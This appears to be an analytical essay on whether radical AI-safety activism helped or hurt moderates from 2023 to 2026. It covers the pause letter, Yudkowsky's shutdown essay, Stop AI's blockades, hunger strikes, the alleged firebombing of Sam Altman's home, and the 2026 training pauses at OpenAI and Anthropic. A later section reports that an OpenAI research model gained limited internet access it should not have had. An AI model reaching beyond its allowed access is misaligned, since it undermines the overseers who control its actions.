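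The European Union was already working on an AI law, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter with their own letter. They disagreed with some of its more alarming claims but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and asked for a global summit instead of a pause. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. The negotiators presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belonged in this group. This threshold was one-tenth of Biden's and, like his, did not require companies that crossed it to stop.

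Bareis and colleagues think that warnings about extinction have already shaped policy, and they want regulators to pay more attention to present harms. But for Europe, they cite only von der Leyen's speech and Bengio's appointment in 2024 to help lead the drafting of a code of practice. Both are signs of respect for the people giving the warnings, but neither shows that the warnings changed the law.

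The laboratory executives who signed the extinction statement could choose their own response to the danger. In July, OpenAI said that superhuman AI could lead to human extinction and promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling such AI. No leading laboratory announced the six-month pause that the pause letter demanded. Anthropic probably came closer than any other laboratory that year when it promised in September to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do, but Anthropic itself would decide when that condition applied.

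### Why states fail to act for humanity

The International Relations scholar Nathan Sears explained this pattern without reference to radicals. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a kind of security policy that would protect humankind as a whole from dangers it creates. In his doctoral dissertation, he asked why states so often fail to do this, and studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

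Sears argued that no world authority can act for humanity, so the great powers decide. Advocates describe the danger in two competing ways. Some say the technology threatens everyone, so the powers must restrain themselves together. Others say a rival threatens the nation, so the nation must get the technology first. The outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each side's advocates have at home, and what the leaders believe. When fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger, the attempt to protect humanity fails.

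Sears died on 16 March 2023, less than two weeks before the essay appeared, so he could not have adjusted his theory to fit it. The events of that autumn fit his theory well. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China two weeks before both countries signed the Bletchley declaration. Yudkowsky had wanted controls on chips too, but as part of a ban that also applied to America.

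This points to a risk for radicals that contrast and assimilation don't cover. They may persuade officials that AI is a matter of survival, and the officials may respond by racing to build it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention that in 2024, a commission advising Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI faster. They also warn that a state that expected a rival to win such a race might attack the rival's data centers before that happened.

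But they point out that national interest can also lead to restraint. States gave up biological weapons programs because they judged it served their own security, before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that fears its enemies will steal an AI model may likewise demand that it be better protected, which also keeps it away from terrorists.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and suggests that timing makes the problem worse. When the atomic bomb was new, leaders did not agree that it threatened humanity. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving up the bomb. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had built their defenses around the weapon. Surveys later found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, yet most didn't name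 it among their country's biggest problems. The threat seemed distant, and they saw nothing they could do about it. Lewis-Jones (2025) adds that the strategic thinking of rival powers gave deterrence an intellectual justification, which made the alternative harder to see.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but ask whether a policy built on that connection would safeguard humanity or globalize power. The same question applies to Yudkowsky's proposed treaty, since he threatens countries that stay outside it.

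The historical record also makes it less likely that the essay greatly reduced official support for the pause letter. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that no attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a security threat to all humanity has succeeded. Sears, however, counted the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as a partial success. By either account, governments have usually refused drastic remedies, even for dangers much better established than AI was in 2023. They would very probably have refused a halt even if TIME had not published the essay.

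### Explaining acceptance afterwards

One objection to securitization theory is that it defines a securitizing move's success as acceptance by the audience, so a scholar can label the result once it is known but could not have predicted it in March 2023. The political science blog Duck of Minerva criticizes the theory's "persistent theoretical underdevelopment", and Uchaev and Kvartalnov call the existing explanations of failed attempts at securitization ad hoc.

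Much of the trouble comes from identifying the audience. Wertman and Kaunert object that earlier scholars listed possible audiences without explaining why some groups' consent was essential and others' was not. Without that explanation, someone can look back at any failure, find a group that refused, and call it decisive. They propose specifying two audiences beforehand, a legal one whose consent the state's rules require and a political one whose consent the people involved believe they need. Floyd rejects the idea of an approving audience altogether and, according to Wertman and Kaunert, thinks it reflects how Wæver believes politics should work more than how it does.

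Sears did better by naming his conditions in advance, but he partly defined failure as a response too weak to remove the danger. Nobody can yet say how strong a response to AI would have to be. Yudkowsky would call Biden's reporting requirements a failure, while anyone who thinks the risk is tiny could call them a success.

The two stages are still useful for sorting the events of 2023, but not for determining whether the essay or the protests caused any of them.

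### A sensible middle or an excuse

The essay may have made mild measures easier to adopt, because an official could present reporting duties as the sensible middle between doing nothing and bombing data centers. Or it may have given officials an excuse to dismiss any halt, even a six-month one, as an idea for extremists. Either would have led to what happened, mild measures and no halt, and the same official could have done both.

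The British government's behavior fits the first possibility best. In about ten weeks, the government went from proposing no new regulator to announcing a global summit. But Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and meetings with the heads of the laboratories all happened in those same weeks. The European law and the White House's AI blueprint were older than the essay.

The second possibility has even less support. Hassabis and Matt Clifford, the summit's organizer, objected to a pause for reasons unrelated to airstrikes. No major government was known to be considering a halt before 29 March, so the essay had little official support to destroy.

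Internal documents could distinguish these possibilities. The most useful would be a memo to Biden or Sunak that set out the options from a shutdown to no action. It would be evidence of contrast if an adviser recommended reporting duties because they would look moderate beside a shutdown, and of assimilation if the adviser rejected the six-month pause because people associated it with airstrikes. Dated drafts of Biden's order would also be valuable, even if they didn't mention Yudkowsky. A draft from before 29 March that already contained the reporting duties would suggest that his essay made no difference to them.

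Biden's presidential records open to public requests in January 2030, five years after he left office, though some restrictions can last longer. British cabinet papers from 2023 will normally reach the National Archives after twenty years. Researchers could interview the people who wrote the drafts much sooner, while they still remember whether anyone mentioned the essay during drafting.

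## Hunger strikes, an attack and the laboratories' own pauses, 2024 to 2026

In the experiments with invented groups, disruptive tactics helped moderates more than extreme demands did, but hardly anyone warning about AI in 2023 used such tactics. From 2024 on, a few activists did, blocking doors and in some cases going on hunger strike. In April 2026, police arrested a man whom prosecutors accuse of trying to murder Sam Altman. By December, OpenAI had halted its most advanced training for eleven days and Anthropic had put off its next large training run. This sequence is consistent with a positive radical flank effect, but the laboratories had other reasons to stop.

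### Stop AI and the locked offices

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, whom Holly Elmore had expelled from PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. *A Brief Guide to Anti-AI Activist Groups*, Longterm Wiki's copy of a guide by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, describes Stop AI as the most radical of the groups protesting over AI. In February 2025, police arrested Reichstadter and two others after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November, according to Goldman, a member of the group's defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. In early December, Reichstadter went to jail, accused of defying a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI.

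On 21 November, between those two events, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing the following April. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

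PauseAI had no part in the alleged threat but still had to put out a statement condemning violence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* appeared the following week and discussed how a growing movement should handle its hardliners. In it, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cites Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks the public disliked. Her organization credits those protests with making home insulation a much bigger issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. She says violence, by contrast, can tarnish a whole movement.

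If Rogers is right, blocking OpenAI's doors might have helped PauseAI, while the alleged threat could only have hurt it. But the public heard about both under the name Stop AI, within nine months of each other.

### Fasting outside the laboratories

In September 2025, Reichstadter began a thirty-day fast outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, and a few others joined in the Bay Area, Britain and India. Trazzi told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that he wanted to do something harder to ignore. So at least one person took up a more radical tactic because the moderate one seemed to achieve nothing, which is the reverse causation that Simpson and colleagues had warned about.

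The protests also grew. Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. Police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors.

Four days later, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike there. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that his main demand was for Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Callender also wanted the company to stop developing AI altogether, spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a warning titled "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026),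 he listed eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one was met. Some did not depend on Anthropic, such as his health falling below limits he had set.

On the eighth day of the strike, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run. Callender was still fasting two days later, on 2 December, so he evidently did not think the delay met any of his conditions. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reported on him that day and described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

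The experiments offer little guidance on hunger strikes because the radicals in them harmed or inconvenienced other people, whereas a hunger striker mainly endangers himself. Onlookers may find that admirable or disturbing, and nobody has tested which reaction would carry over to their view of a moderate group.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters.

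Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama threw the bomb, went to the headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), the federal complaint alleges that he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document in which he said he planned to kill Altman and wrote of humanity's "impending extinction". The document also appeared to list other AI executives.

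On 5 May, he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Associated Press, 2026). He also faces federal charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters in April that he was having an acute mental health crisis and that the case was "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

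PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and all violence, and wishes Altman and his family safety. It says Moreno-Gama joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where, according to that group, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone told him it would.

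In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan calls Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member with six "community roles", while PauseAI says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Both may be describing the same facts, because a "role" on Discord can be just a label attached to a username. Tan also writes that PauseAI deleted Moreno-Gama's messages after the attack. PauseAI says a moderator began deleting them, as usual when banning someone, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might need them.

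The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, also condemned the attack. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI, according to Fortune (2026). In the Austrian experiment, moderates who disowned radicals gained support, and in this case moderates condemned the attack within days.

Yudkowsky's reply, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, is mostly about the difference between law and private violence. He also argues on practical grounds that stopping one coal plant prevents some warming, but stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die slightly later. He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, and that factions that abandon morality lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. He was warning of something like a negative radical flank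 effect, although his critics consider Yudkowsky himself the radical.

Tan's objection that Yudkowsky's restraint is "strategic, not moral" is unfair, because Yudkowsky also writes in the essay that people would be right to feel frightened and offended by private violence. A practical argument is also the only kind likely to persuade someone who already believes that saving humanity excuses anything.

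### Who got the blame

Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote two days after the attack that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI in general. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised by extreme action when prominent people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. Tech Policy Press argued more broadly that fear of the end times can drive people to do things they otherwise would not, and compared such fears to those of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

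Tan went furthest in connecting the attack to 2023. He quotes the shutdown essay's prediction that everyone on Earth will die, and says Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers", without mentioning a treaty. He then turns to the Future of Life Institute's money and to people who fund "open letters". This is a clear case of assimilation, since it places the publisher of the pause letter in the same chain of responsibility as a man accused of attempted murder. Tan could have supported this link by noting that the Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman, so the two organizations are closer than they were when PauseAI first protested in Brussels.

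Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, the link to the shutdown essay is weak. According to Tan, the book Moreno-Gama recommended on Discord was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published in 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. Moreno-Gama was about 17 when the essay came out, and the court reporting includes no claim that he read it. Fear of extinction had many other sources by 2026, including the statement that Altman signed. If the defense is right about psychosis, it is even harder to tell what any text contributed.

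People also turned violent over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No data centers". Opponents of data centers often worry about noise and power bills, though Tan treats the shooting as a product of the same ideology. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that such groups were easy to conflate and that it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of peaceful ones.

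In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Duffy quotes a more hopeful view from Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements. He said radical outbursts had historically given moderates more credibility, and that the AI movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe. He spoke within about a week of the attack, before anyone could have measured its effect. Chenoweth and Schock's data on armed struggles is less encouraging, though a lone attacker differs from an armed campaign.

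OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, publicly objected to lumping critics together as "doomers", then said he had read Lehane's full remarks and had a better opinion of them. Wolfe's first post still shows that at least one employee of the company under attack could easily tell moderates from radicals.

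### PauseAI beside Stop AI

In 2023 PauseAI was the most visible group in street protests. By 2026, reporters were placing it between Stop AI and organizations such as ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers. Duffy writes that "mainstream" safety groups quickly distanced themselves from the attack, and quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, on the need for peaceful, lawful advocacy. Stop AI's presence changed where PauseAI was placed, but PauseAI has hardly softened its demands. It wants a binding treaty to stop the training of the most capable systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it.

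PauseAI's leaders have described their position using a scheme by Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, who thought a successful movement needs citizens, reformers, rebels and "change agents". They see PauseAI as a change agent, which means organizing ordinary people into a constituency that politicians can count, and they leave rebellion to others. They concede that a radical flank widens the range of acceptable opinion, but they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. They say an association with violence would be "catastrophic" if PauseAI did not act on it quickly.

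That is difficult when the groups have similar names and a shared history. Goldman's article describes them as "two anti-AI groups with similar names", and both had to answer questions about the same suspect. Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and Dasch and colleagues suspected that a shared past makes it harder for people to judge two groups separately. Elmore told Goldman that she expected the public to learn the difference as it learned more about AI.

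Looking more moderate also does not necessarily bring a group more money, members or influence. PauseAI has grown, with organizers in more than 15 countries and a London protest of 300 people, which it calls the largest on AI safety up to then. But it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and in 2026 its leaders warned that their money would run out in October. At a conference PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with its position but said she needed more public support before she could act. Her answer makes it unlikely that she came because Stop AI had blocked a door in San Francisco.

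### What the laboratories stopped

From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August, OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

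Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It is continuing smaller experiments.

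A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it this month.

| | What stops or slows | Who must comply | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
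| Pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months |
| Shutdown essay, 2023 | All large training runs | Every country | Indefinitely |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, if the government orders it | AI companies | As long as the government requires |

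OpenAI's halt lasted about 6 percent as long as the one demanded in the pause letter. Anthropic's will last just under a quarter as long, unless the company extends it. Each company acted alone, but the letter's signers wanted all the key laboratories to stop together. A halt by one company has much less effect. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Hassabis had rejected the pause in 2023 for much the same reason.

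The draft law is closer to the government moratorium that the pause letter proposed as a fallback, but far from Yudkowsky's ceiling on computing power. If the government held progress to half its usual speed, a system due in one year would arrive in two, whereas Yudkowsky wants it delayed until someone knows how to make it safe.

### Who can claim the credit

These pauses vindicate the supporters of a halt on one point. Two leading laboratories have now interrupted their own training for safety, which skeptics in 2023 could say would never happen. Neither Altman nor Amodei had signed the pause letter. The pauses do not support the rest of Yudkowsky's case, though the forecast of two to three days suggests he is right that one company's restraint achieves almost nothing because its competitors will carry on.

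It is much harder to show that the radicals of 2023 brought the pauses about. OpenAI said it paused because of an incident in which a model reached the internet when it shouldn't have, which would worry a company even if it had never heard of PauseAI. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, but the company's models had become far more powerful. According to Davis, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that its technology had passed a threshold that required precautions against recursive self-improvement, which was not true of GPT-4.

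Warnings from inside the laboratories also came shortly before the pauses. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Because he had worked at both companies, he did not need the contrast with Yudkowsky to look credible. Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone, and that within days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. OpenAI's September halt began less than two weeks later.

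Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, called the alarm over Coxon a "psy op". He was responding to Parker Thayer, a researcher who argued that Coxon's thread looked like the start of a publicity campaign for regulation. Thayer found that the accounts of "AI doomers" had spread the thread within the first minutes of its posting. If so, people who already believed in the danger may have helped Coxon reach Congress. The wider movement would then have contributed by providing an organized audience, not by making anyone else look moderate.

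Official policy had also moved away from the moderates. Transformer notes that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI law. If the shutdown essay had made mild regulation look sensible in 2023, the benefit did not last. Anyone who credits the essay with the 2026 pauses has to explain why its influence faded and then returned just as models became more dangerous.

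A few direct links connect the early radicals to later events. In one case, the shutdown essay brought the moderates a capable recruit who later embarrassed them. John Sherman, a video producer who now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, told Transformer that he became involved after coming across the essay. The Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction statement, hired him as director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

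Yudkowsky now has access to politicians. He and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and in September Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says he told the sponsors of a proposed ban on new data centers, whom he doesn't name, that a machine in another country could kill Americans just as easily. They later added restrictions on exporting chips, and he thinks his words plausibly had an effect. This is the best evidence that a radical of 2023 influenced a bill in 2026, but he seems to have done it by advising the sponsors, which is ordinary persuasion. In a radical flank effect, his more extreme position would have helped someone else's milder bill.

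OpenAI's internal messages from the days before 20 September would show who proposed a halt and whether they mentioned protesters, the pause letter or only the model that had got onto the internet. At Anthropic, dated drafts of its September 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind could show whether that promise was older than the pause letter and the shutdown essay.

Interviewers could also ask employees who pressed for the pauses what first persuaded them to take extinction seriously, and when. If many gave Sherman's answer, the essay would have mattered by recruiting people. Early versions of the SAFE AI Act and its drafters' notes could show whether Sanders, a sitting senator, acted as the radical flank, with an aide choosing a speed limit because a ban like his looked too extreme.
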